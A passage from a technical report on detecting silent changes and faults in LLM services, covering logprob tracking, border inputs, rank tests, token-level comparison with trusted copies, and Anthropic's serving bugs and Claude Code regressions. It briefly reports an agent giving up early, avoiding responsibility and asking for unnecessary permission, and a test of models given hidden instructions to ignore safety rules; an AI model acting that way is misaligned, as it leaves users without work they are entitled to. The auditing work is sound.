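| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs assume one new reply to each prompt every hour, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Each comparison used ten replies per prompt from each version, so collecting the new version's replies at that rate would take ten hours.

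The saving is beyond doubt, but logprob tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because their confidence intervals overlap. The methods differed more on the smallest changes. When Chauvin and colleagues set weights to zero, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only once half of the weights were zero. The algebra questions reached it at a sixteenth, and logprob tracking at a thousandth or less. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own paper largely because many of these changes are much smaller than quantization to 4 bits.

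All of the methods did poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step. A longer prompt helped very little. The longest of the 16 the team tried, at 33 tokens, raised the AUC by only about 0.01.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked the 189 commercial endpoints mentioned earlier, hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the previous 24 and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from 7 companies. That is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to stay the same.

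No provider confirmed any of the 37. The team had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many changes the method missed.

The field study probably missed many small changes, because an alarm required an $S$ of at least 1, which means that the probabilities of the listed tokens had changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. This fixed threshold made the study far less sensitive than the method had been on TinyChange. With 24-hour windows, the detection lag also depends on the size of the change. After an abrupt change, $S$ grows as new replies fill the later window and peaks after a day, so a large change may trigger an alarm within hours and a smaller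 one only near the end of the day.

### Services that return no logprobs

Many services don't offer logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned any. Access can also become more expensive without notice. Starting in September 2025, requests to GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter had to allow at least 16 output tokens, though OpenAI's own API still accepted a limit of one.

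Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, offer a method that needs only the text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest first token. If the model's raw scores for two leading tokens differ by $g$, and the other tokens are negligible, the probability of the higher-scoring one at temperature $T$ is

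$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

When two tokens are exactly tied, the gap $g$ between their logits is 0, and each appears half the time at any temperature above 0. If a tiny change to the model raises $g$ to 0.1, the leading token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 52.5%, which would take thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears. On an ordinary prompt the same change has no visible effect, because a token that leads by 5 still leads by 4.9 or 5.1.

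Exact ties between tokens should be very rare, but limited precision and noise on live servers make them common in practice. To find them, the program sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, called border inputs, as a baseline, and each later check uses only three replies per prompt. If two tokens are tied, the chance that all three replies agree is 1/4, so the chance that this happens on all five prompts is 1/1,024. Agreement on all five therefore means the ties have probably broken.

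On an enlarged TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Logprob tracking was somewhat better where logprobs were available. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Hidden reasoning is a newer obstacle. Two endpoints left the model's preliminary reasoning out of the reply, so the program could not read the first token.

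In a trial that checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, the method found 8 lasting changes. One of them has outside confirmation, which the logprob study lacked. According to its public changelog, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters on January 29, 2026. The analysis counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which would add four days to the detection lag in live use.

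### A trusted copy as the baseline

Comparing a service's outputs with its own past outputs cannot reveal a fault that was there from the beginning. The audit of Llama endpoints avoided this problem because the researchers could run the published weights themselves. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes fuller use of a local copy of the model, with a method that needs only one reply from the service to each prompt.

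For each prompt, the tester also collects 100 replies from the trusted copy. The tester then scores how unusual the wording of each of the 101 replies is by finding every token's rank among the copy's possible next tokens, where 1 is the most likely, and averaging the logarithms of those ranks. A reply made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and more unusual replies score higher.

The next step is to find where the service's reply falls among the copy's. If it scores higher than 37 of the 100, its rank $r$ is 0.37, with any ties broken at random. When the service runs the same model, its reply is no more likely to fall in one place than another, so over many prompts the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A damaged model tends to choose less likely words, which pushes the ranks towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic, here called $W$, measures how far $n$ ranks, sorted from the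 lowest, $r_1$, to the highest, $r_n$, depart from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are evenly spaced and give the minimum value, 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.59. Chance alone produces a value above roughly 0.46 in only about 1 in 20 tests, so a tester working at the 5% level would conclude from the 0.59 that the models differ.

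Zhu and colleagues tried the rank test on 100 questions at a time from real conversations with ChatGPT. They varied the share of replies from an altered model between none and all, and averaged the test's power over that range. A test that detects nothing averages about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. The rank test averaged 0.39, 0.64 and 0.59 for three open models quantized to 4 bits, while Model Equality Testing averaged 0.21, 0.63 and 0.50 with the same number of requests. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. Quantization to 8 bits was almost undetectable, and the rank test averaged 0.05 for two of the three models.

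The trusted copy doesn't drift, and the tester can generate as many reference replies from it as the budget allows. It also makes varied prompts practical, because the tester doesn't have to store replies to each one. An outsider can have such a copy only if the weights are public. The provider always has the weights and can run them on a simple, slow and carefully checked setup as a reference for its production servers.

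### Change and harm

Every planned update of a model changes its replies, and a good test for change will detect the difference. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would almost certainly have triggered an alarm on the day of its release, but a harmless update would have triggered one too. An alarm after a planned release is therefore not evidence of harm.

The size of the change is also a poor guide to how much performance has changed. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints or model versions with the difference in their success rates. They found a moderate relation, with the MMD accounting for about 39% of the variation. In one case the MMD was very large although both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because one wrote faulty programs and the other wrote gibberish.

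Trivial differences can trigger an alarm too. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, Model Equality Testing reported a difference in every trial. The service was dropping the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position and ruined the position-by-position comparison. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference in only 21% of trials. In the logprob study, one of the 37 suspected changes altered only the text of the tokens and not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. Such differences can still cause problems. In 2023, a few formatting marks stopped GPT-4's programs from running.

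An alarm is much more informative when nothing should have changed. Engineers often move a model to new chips, a new compiler or a faster serving program and expect its replies to stay the same apart from rounding. That expectation is realistic. When Zhu and colleagues ran three models on two kinds of graphics chip, the rank test reported a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, not far above the 5% expected by chance. If a test on newly converted servers reports a difference far more often than that, the conversion has had an unintended effect. An alarm when the provider has no record of a release also points to an unintended change.

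Outside customers don't have those records, but they can use the cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one, as Chauvin and colleagues recommend. If alarms were as frequent as in their field study, a company that depends on one endpoint would run a graded evaluation about once a year instead of every day. Some harmful changes don't trigger the cheap test, so this approach makes sense only if most do.

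### Faults that a fixed prompt misses

A canary prompt with one letter of input and one token of output tests very little of the system. If a fault affects only conversations longer than 50,000 tokens, the canary's logprobs stay the same. A single output token also can't show that a setting is making replies end too early. And because logprobs measure the model's probabilities before the sampling code draws a token, a fault in that step may corrupt the text without changing the logprobs.

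However, canary prompts can sometimes detect a change that affects long conversations. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. If the cause was an update to the weights, the first token's probabilities probably shifted too, and a canary prompt could have revealed that the model was different. But only a test with long conversations could have shown how its behavior in them had changed. A prompt sent to the API also cannot reveal a fault in the harness.

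Longer and more varied prompts test more of the system but cost more. Spreading the same number of requests over several prompts can make the test more sensitive for the same money. In the border-input experiments of Chauvin and colleagues, ten replies to each of five prompts detected more changes than 50 replies to one prompt. In the 2024 audit, programming tasks and general instructions exposed more deviating endpoints than Wikipedia snippets did. But each kind of prompt can detect only the faults that affect it, and the tester has to guess in advance which kinds will matter.

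Faults that affect only a few servers are even harder for an outsider to detect. If 0.8% of requests reach a faulty server, as in the early stage of Anthropic's routing error, a tester who sends one prompt an hour will get a faulty reply about once every five days and none on 82% of days. A single faulty reply is also averaged with the day's 23 normal ones. To move that average by 1, the threshold in the field study, its logprobs would have to differ from the normal ones by 24, which is a change in probability by a factor of more than 20 billion. If 16% of requests reached a faulty server, the faulty replies' logprobs would still have to differ by about 6.

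Sticky routing can keep sending a tester's requests to the same server, so the result depends on which server that is. Repeated tests on a healthy server will never reveal the fault, while tests on the faulty one will show a total failure that most users never experience. Testing from several accounts and regions reduces this problem, but it still relies on the service handling test queries like any others, and a provider could recognize such queries and treat them differently.

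The provider can remove most of the chance involved in reaching a faulty server by sending the canary prompt directly to every group of servers and comparing their replies. Groups that run the same model should give the same distribution of replies, so the provider can spot one that differs without a stored baseline, even on the day of a planned update. If all the groups share a fault, their replies will still match, and the provider needs a trusted copy of the model or a graded score to find it.

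## Continuous evaluation on production servers

Continuous production evaluation repeatedly runs scored tests on the servers and software that answer users. An offline evaluation can use the same tasks and scoring, but it skips the production routing and may run on machines with different chips, batch sizes or sampling code.

A provider can send the tasks through the public API or directly to each group of servers. Tasks sent through the API are routed like any user's requests, so a routing mistake affects the scores. Sending tasks directly lets engineers find which group gives worse answers. Either way, a program stores each score with the time, server group, chip type and software version. It then compares each group's scores with that group's earlier scores and with the other groups' scores, for instance on a CUSUM chart. After an alarm, engineers can look up what changed just before the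 scores fell.

The tests have to run on a schedule because an offline evaluation tied to model releases would miss the many changes to a live service that don't involve a new model. Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025, for example, all arose in the serving stack.

### Three overlapping faults

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's postmortem, engineers had configured these servers for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens at once. Shorter requests got worse answers there, although Anthropic doesn't explain why. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16%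 of Sonnet 4 requests.

About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted, and sticky routing gave some of them many bad replies in a row. The fault was far less common on other companies' clouds, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below one request in 250,000 on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and took two more weeks to extend it to every platform.

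The fault could last that long because the wrong servers still returned normal-looking replies. In January 2026, a configuration mismatch at Anthropic again made the load balancer distribute traffic unevenly, but this time it overloaded some servers and users got errors. The disruption lasted a total of about two hours across two incidents, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026).

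The second fault of 2025, output corruption, began on August 25, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPUs (AI chips designed by Google). A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users got Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code. In a notice quoted by Willison, Anthropic said the problem affected Claude Opus 4.1 for the 56.5 hours before 02:00 UTC on August 28. It attributed the problem to a rollout of serving software, which it had reversed for that model. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until September 2, so Anthropic had apparently not yet worked out which models the change affected.

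The third fault came from new sampling code that Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). On some requests, the code excluded the most likely next token. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Opus 3, an older model, only on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the same bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. Sonnet 4 may therefore have had all three faults at once for about a week, and fixing one would not have fixed the others.

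### How the likeliest token disappeared

To apply top-p sampling, the code first has to find the likeliest tokens. Anthropic spreads each model over tens of chips or more, so sorting all the candidates means moving data between chips. To save time, its TPU servers used an approximate "top-k" operation, which quickly picks out the $k$ most likely tokens. The approximation can make mistakes among the least likely candidates, which shouldn't affect quality. The fault developed in four steps:

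1. The models calculate token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's vector processor works in 32 bits. The compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Operations at different precisions could then disagree about which token was likeliest, and that token sometimes dropped out.
2. In December 2024 engineers noticed this happening at temperature 0 and added a workaround.
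3. In August 2025 they traced the disagreement to the mixed precision, rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results, so the likeliest token could again be missing.

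A simplified example shows how mixed precision can lose a token. The 16-bit format stores 0.4008 as about 0.4004. If one operation records the highest probability as 0.4008 and another keeps only tokens that reach that value, the most likely token drops out because its probability was rounded to 0.4004.

Losing the most likely token does the most damage when the model is most certain. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% after "The capital of France is", a server that loses this token has to choose from candidates that share the remaining 5%. When several words would fit, the text usually still reads well with the second choice.

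With this bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact top-k operation, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why the existing checks missed them

Before these incidents, Anthropic checked its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. The company concedes in its postmortem that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a wrong word, and still reaches the right answer, so a benchmark that marks only the final answer counts the response as a success.

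A canary release can't catch a regression that the tests miss, because the canary group's scores will still look normal. It also runs for a limited time, so it could miss a problem like the routing error, which affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks.

Symptoms differed across platforms, so user reports seemed to contradict each other and pointed to no single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them to a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic's privacy controls also restrict when its engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore often couldn't examine the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs.

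### Making a test sensitive to broken servers

Anthropic says it has since developed evaluations that distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, but it doesn't describe them. The sample-size formula gives some idea of what such evaluations require.

Easy tasks are better than hard ones for finding a broken server. Benchmarks for comparing models contain hard tasks because a task that every model solves can't show which model is better. Suppose a fault ruins 5% of the answers that would otherwise be right. On tasks that the healthy model solves half the time, the success rate falls from 50% to 47.5%, and a team needs about 6,300 trials per version to detect the change. On tasks that it solves 99% of the time, the rate falls to about 94%, and 210 trials per version are enough because the drop is twice as large and the healthy model's scores hardly vary.

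The test should also leave the model no chance to recover from an error. Suppose a server drops the most likely token at one position in a thousand, each reply has 500 tokens, and the model recovers from 19 out of 20 of these errors. A success rate of 80% then falls to 78%, which takes about 6,500 trials per version to detect. Engineers could ask the model to copy out 500 tokens of serial numbers and accept only a perfect copy, so that a single error fails the trial. If the model succeeds 99% of the time on a working server, it succeeds about 60% of the time on the faulty one, and 13 trials per version will usually reveal the difference.

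A copying test won't reveal every fault. It has to use the live service's temperature and top-p settings. It also has to run at the service's batch sizes, because the top-k bug appeared only at some of them. Finding other faults requires tests with long conversations, several languages or tool use. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi K2 model, compared tool calls from other companies' copies of the model with those from a reference copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that some copies were only 61% to 72% similar.

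### Simple checks on live replies

A program can detect some faults without a reference answer. It can look for Thai characters in a reply to an English question, parse any code to find syntax errors, and check that structured data and tool calls are well formed. Gu and colleagues found malformed data, broken tool calls and endlessly repeated text among the symptoms of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang.

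Such a program can check the replies users receive, which far outnumber test replies. Anthropic has not published the rate of the output corruption, but suppose one English reply in 10,000 contained stray characters. A check of 1,000 test replies before a release would miss the fault 90% of the time. Checking 30,000 live replies would give a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted reply, and a service with millions of users produces that many replies quickly. The program can report only the counts, so no engineer has to read the conversations.

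The alarm threshold can't be zero because some users ask for translations or deliberately request incomplete code, so the program has to compare the current rate with the usual one. If 1% of code blocks normally fail to parse and a fault raises this to 1.5%, the program needs about 7,700 blocks from each period to detect the increase. These checks can't detect a fault that produces fluent, well-formed but worse text, as the top-k bug mostly did.

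### Comparing tokens with a trusted copy

A provider can also test the serving stack token by token. Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, developed Token-DiFR, which compares each token in a reply with the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. The two could normally differ by chance, but the method removes most of this random variation by reusing the random seed, the number from which the sampling code generates its random choices.

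Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's raw score, or logit, and taking the highest total. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. With the same seed, the trusted copy can generate the same random numbers. The check then works as follows:

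1. The provider stores the prompt, the reply and the seed.
2. The trusted copy reads the prompt and the finished reply in a single pass and calculates the logit $\ell_i$ of every candidate token $i$ at each position. Reading text in this way is typically three to five times faster than generating it.
3. From the seed, the program recreates the random number $g_i$ for each candidate and calculates $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$, where $T$ is the temperature.
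4. If the reply contains token $t$, its score at that position is $\max_i z_i - z_t$, up to a fixed maximum. A token that top-p or top-k sampling should have excluded gets the maximum.
5. The program averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the average for healthy servers.

For example, suppose token A has a logit of 3.0 and a random number of 0.2, and token B has 1.0 and 0.9. At a temperature of 1 the totals are 3.2 and 1.9, so a server working correctly picks A and scores 0. A server that wrongly drops A picks B and scores 1.3. Rounding changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so it produces much smaller scores. A stray Thai character in an English sentence would almost certainly get the maximum score.

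In experiments on three open models, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when nothing was wrong. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting a milder change, which stored the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Another test simulated a bug resembling Anthropic's top-k fault. At 1% of positions, the sampling code ignored the probabilities and picked at random from the top 2 tokens in one version and the top 32 in the other. The method detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate the top-2 version from the ordinary differences between types of chip. Giving more weight to rare, large scores solved the problem, and so did running the trusted copy on the same kind of chip as the server.

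If a provider runs its trusted copy on the same chips and with the same compiler as the production server, the copy could reproduce a compiler bug and agree with the faulty server. The code that exposed Anthropic's top-k bug, for example, gave correct results on CPUs. A provider therefore needs at least one reference that shares as little hardware and software as possible with the production system, even if it is slower and its comparisons are noisier.

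Karvonen and colleagues also tested a faster method, which compares the model's internal values instead of its tokens. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. However, it checks only the calculation of probabilities, so it would miss a fault in the sampling code, such as the lost token. Neither method can detect a flaw in the weights, because the trusted copy has the same weights. The researchers have not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

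Internal values are most useful after an alarm, for finding the cause. The diagnosis program of Gu and colleagues runs a model in both a suspect serving program and a trusted one, and compares the output of each component with an error ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $X_T$ is the suspect program's output, $X_R$ is the trusted program's output at the same low precision, $Y_R$ is the trusted program's output at full precision, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the trusted output by 0.010 and the suspect output is off by 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, which is probably harmless, whereas an error of 0.050 would give a ratio of 5. The diagnostic program looks for the earliest component at which the ratio rises and stays high. It identified the cause of known bugs on the first attempt 80% of the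 time, at about $30 a case, and found four new bugs that the developers confirmed. It covers only faults in the model's code and the low-level chip programs, so it would not have found Anthropic's routing error.

### What the announced remedies would have caught

Anthropic announced four changes to its testing. The estimates in this table assume 1,000 test requests a day. They are rough, because Anthropic hasn't published how often the corruption and the lost token occurred.

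| Remedy | Routing error | Output corruption | Lost token |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations before release | No | Only with many replies | Yes, at the affected batch sizes |
| Continuous evaluation in production | About a day to a week after August 29 | Possibly weeks | Same day, with exact copying |
| Tests for unexpected characters | No | Yes, if common enough to appear in the tests | No |
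| Better debugging tools | Faster diagnosis | Faster diagnosis | Faster diagnosis |

Anthropic proposed continuous evaluation specifically for the routing error. If misrouting cut the success rate of affected requests from 80% to 40%, detecting the error from scores alone would take about eight months at the initial share of 0.8% of requests misrouted. It would take less than a day at the peak share of 16%, and about a week at an average of 5%. Continuous evaluation could therefore have shortened the period of damage after August 29, but it would probably have missed the error during the first three weeks.

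Testing each server group directly would help only if engineers thought to send short requests to servers meant for long ones. A simpler check is to record which servers handle each test request, without grading the answers. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about 370 short requests, each in a new conversation, would give a 95% chance that at least one reached the wrong servers. At 1,000 requests a day, this check would probably have caught the error on August 5.

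Testing for unexpected characters is the right remedy for the output corruption, but Anthropic added the test to its deployment process, where it checks only replies generated during deployment. Running the same test on live replies would catch rarer corruption, and could have shortened the corruption from 56.5 hours on Opus 4.1 and eight days on Sonnet 4 to a few hours or less.

The lost token prompted the sharpest criticism. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check a small piece of code against known correct results. He objected that Anthropic responded simply by relying more on evaluations. A test that compared the approximate operation with an exact one at many batch sizes might well have exposed the bug before release. *Beyond Microservices* (2026)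 cites a study of bugs in vLLM and another widely used library. The existing tests had missed most of them, often because the test cases were inadequate.

The top-k bug would have been hard to catch with a unit test because it depended on which operations ran before and after it. The operation could have passed a test in isolation while the full system failed. Unit tests and production evaluations complement each other here, but switching to an exact operation was more effective than either because it removed the faulty code.

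### Costs and outside trackers

At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, 1,000 test replies of 500 tokens each cost about $6 in output tokens. In the example of the lost token, 6,500 ordinary tasks would cost about $39 and 13 copying tasks about 8 cents. A provider pays only for computing time on its own machines, so cost is unlikely to prevent it from running such tests every hour. Tests in which a coding agent works through a large project cost much more, because each task involves many calls to the model.

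Even small costs can stop volunteers from running continuous evaluations. DailyBench ran a version of HELM Lite, a collection of standard benchmarks, at about 25 cents a run, or $365 a year for each model. Its developer, Jacob Phillips, spent about $200 in 40 days and then stopped because of the cost. Checking an average commercial endpoint every hour with the border inputs of Chauvin and colleagues costs about 52 cents a year, but this check detects only that the output has changed.

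Some newer projects take the cheaper approach. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes Stability Monitor, which repeatedly samples replies from public endpoints and tests whether their distribution has shifted. It detected large differences in stability between providers of the same model and within single providers.

MarginLab, a company independent of the model developers, scores real tasks, which is a more expensive method. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* says that Anthropic's postmortem prompted the project. MarginLab runs the latest version of Claude Code on selected software engineering problems every day and checks for statistically significant declines in performance. qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* reported that the tracker showed a significant drop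 of about 4% over a month.

A 4-point drop is near the limit of what a small daily test can detect. With 50 tasks a day and a success rate near 50%, one day's score has a standard deviation of 7 points. The difference between two 30-day averages has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 4-point drop is 2.2 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone who checks the chart every day and reports the worst month would often find a drop that large by chance.

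A real fall in MarginLab's scores could come from the weights, the serving stack or Claude Code itself, because the tracker always installs the newest release of Claude Code. Testing only through the API would narrow the cause to the weights or the serving stack, but it would have missed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reported that those faults did not affect the API.

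## Testing the product around an unchanged model

A test sent to the API skips the harness because the tester supplies the system prompt, settings and earlier turns. A fault in the harness therefore doesn't change the test's score. In spring 2026, Anthropic could immediately confirm that its API was sound, yet Claude Code had become worse in three ways, and so had Claude Cowork, which shares part of Claude Code's harness.

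The harness affects results even when nothing is broken. In data company Snorkel AI's ranking of coding agents, the model Kimi K2.5 came 27th with its developer's own harness and 31st with Claude Code, at about three times the cost.

### What an end-to-end test has to include

An end-to-end test runs the whole product as a customer would. The tester installs the build that customers download and uses an ordinary customer account, because employees' accounts may have experimental features. The tester also leaves every setting at its default, because a test script that always sets effort to high, for example, would miss a drop in the default to medium.

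The test has to cover whole sessions as well as single tasks. Benchmarks usually start a new session for each task, but users often return to old ones. Willison counted 11 open Claude Code sessions and estimated that he spent more time prompting in sessions he had left for an hour or more than in recent ones. A session-level test can run the same series of requests twice, once without interruption and once with a long break in the middle. The tester then compares the finished code, the number of files the agent read more than once, and the number of tokens it used. Since both runs use the same build and tasks, a consistent difference suggests that the cause is how the harness handles the break. Many sessions can sit idle at once, so the tester doesn't have to wait for each break separately.

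When a product's score falls, running similar tasks through the API with a fixed prompt helps find the cause. If the API score has not fallen too, the fault is probably in the harness.

End-to-end tests of a coding agent are expensive. The developer of the MarginLab tracker estimated on Hacker News that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 each. In another thread there, a co-author of the SWE-bench programming benchmark recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day, which would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at the same price per task. A provider pays less on its own machines, but an outside tester would struggle to afford that many runs.

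### Lower effort by default

Anthropic set the default effort to high when it introduced Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026. The model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Claude Code sends the effort setting to the API with each request, so the model was running at the effort level specified in the request.

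Anthropic's evaluations showed a slight overall loss of intelligence, but the loss may have been larger on hard tasks, which would matter most to developers who mainly work on them. Anthropic has not published the scores. Reporting them separately by difficulty would show whether the loss was larger on hard tasks.

After the first complaints, Anthropic added a notice at startup and an easier way to choose the effort level, but most users kept the default. On April 7, after 34 days, the company restored high effort as the default, and it later set an even higher one for Opus 4.7.

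By then, one customer had measured a change in whole sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from studying the code before changing it towards editing straight away. She also counted the times the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. That count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* (2026).

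Laurenzo's logs showed a change in behavior more clearly than its cause. She linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that this update affected only the display. He also pointed to the lower default effort, which fits the timing of the March rise better. Her tasks may also have changed during those weeks, and logs of ordinary work can't rule that out the way a repeated test can.

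### The bug that erased earlier reasoning

The second fault came from an attempt to save money and time in old sessions. Claude's servers cache their work on a conversation so that they don't have to process all of it again for each new request. They delete the cache after a period of inactivity, so the next request is slower and uses more of the customer's allowance. InfoQ reports that Cherny gave the extreme example of a conversation with 900,000 tokens.

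On March 26 Anthropic released a change intended to shorten that first request. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would send the API an instruction to remove all but the latest block of the model's reasoning. It was supposed to do this once and then let reasoning accumulate again, but a bug made it resend the instruction on every later turn.

In a hypothetical session that illustrates the effect, a developer and the agent work on a website before lunch, and the agent's last block of reasoning is C. After lunch, the developer asks for a faster report page. While working on it, the agent notices a function that looks unused but concludes in reasoning block D that the nightly billing job needs it. The developer then asks the agent to rename a variable, which produces block E, and after that to remove any unused code.

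| Request after the break | Earlier reasoning available as designed | Earlier reasoning available with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Make the report page faster | C | C |
| Rename a variable | C, D | D |
| Remove unused code | C, D, E | E |

By the third request, the conversation still contains the messages and file changes, but no longer the agent's reason for keeping the function. The agent may investigate the function again or delete it. If the developer sends a message while the agent is using a tool, that message starts a new turn, and the agent can lose its reasoning about the task in progress.

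Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. They also complained of reaching their usage limits too soon, which Anthropic believes had the same cause. A cache is useful only if the start of a request matches what the server has stored. Removing reasoning on every turn broke the match, so the servers had to reprocess much of the conversation each time.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, which these checks evidently didn't cover well enough. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from the investigators. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages for employees. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even on the public build. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the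 cause, and released a fix on April 10, fifteen days after the bug appeared.

A test can detect this bug without grading any code. It can resume an idle session, record the requests that Claude Code sends, and check that exactly one contains the instruction to remove reasoning. Because a display experiment suppressed the bug, the test would have to run with each version of the display that customers had.

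### The limit on words

The third fault was a single addition to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, and before its release Anthropic added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". The same instruction limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

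Anthropic doesn't explain why the limit harmed code quality, but it does say that the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. Text between tool calls can serve as working notes, and in 2023 GPT-4 did worse at recognizing prime numbers when it stopped reasoning in writing. The limit may have had the same effect on a smaller scale.

The original evaluations were too narrow to reveal the harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, four days after the release.

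MarginLab's tracker runs 200 tasks in four days, so it could hardly have detected such a small drop in that time. Even after 350 tasks, a change must be at least about 4.8 points to be statistically significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*.

Releasing the prompt with a new model also made the prompt's effect harder to isolate, because Opus 4.7 users got new weights and new instructions on the same day. But the prompt also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, whose weights had not changed. Running the same tasks on either of these with the old and new prompts would have separated the prompt's effect from that of the new weights.

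### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic identified the harmful instruction by ablation, which means removing part of a system to find out what that part does. For a prompt $P$, engineers first measure the average score $S(P)$ on a set of tasks. They then remove line $i$, run the tasks again, and calculate

$$\Delta_i = S(P \text{ without line } i) - S(P).$$

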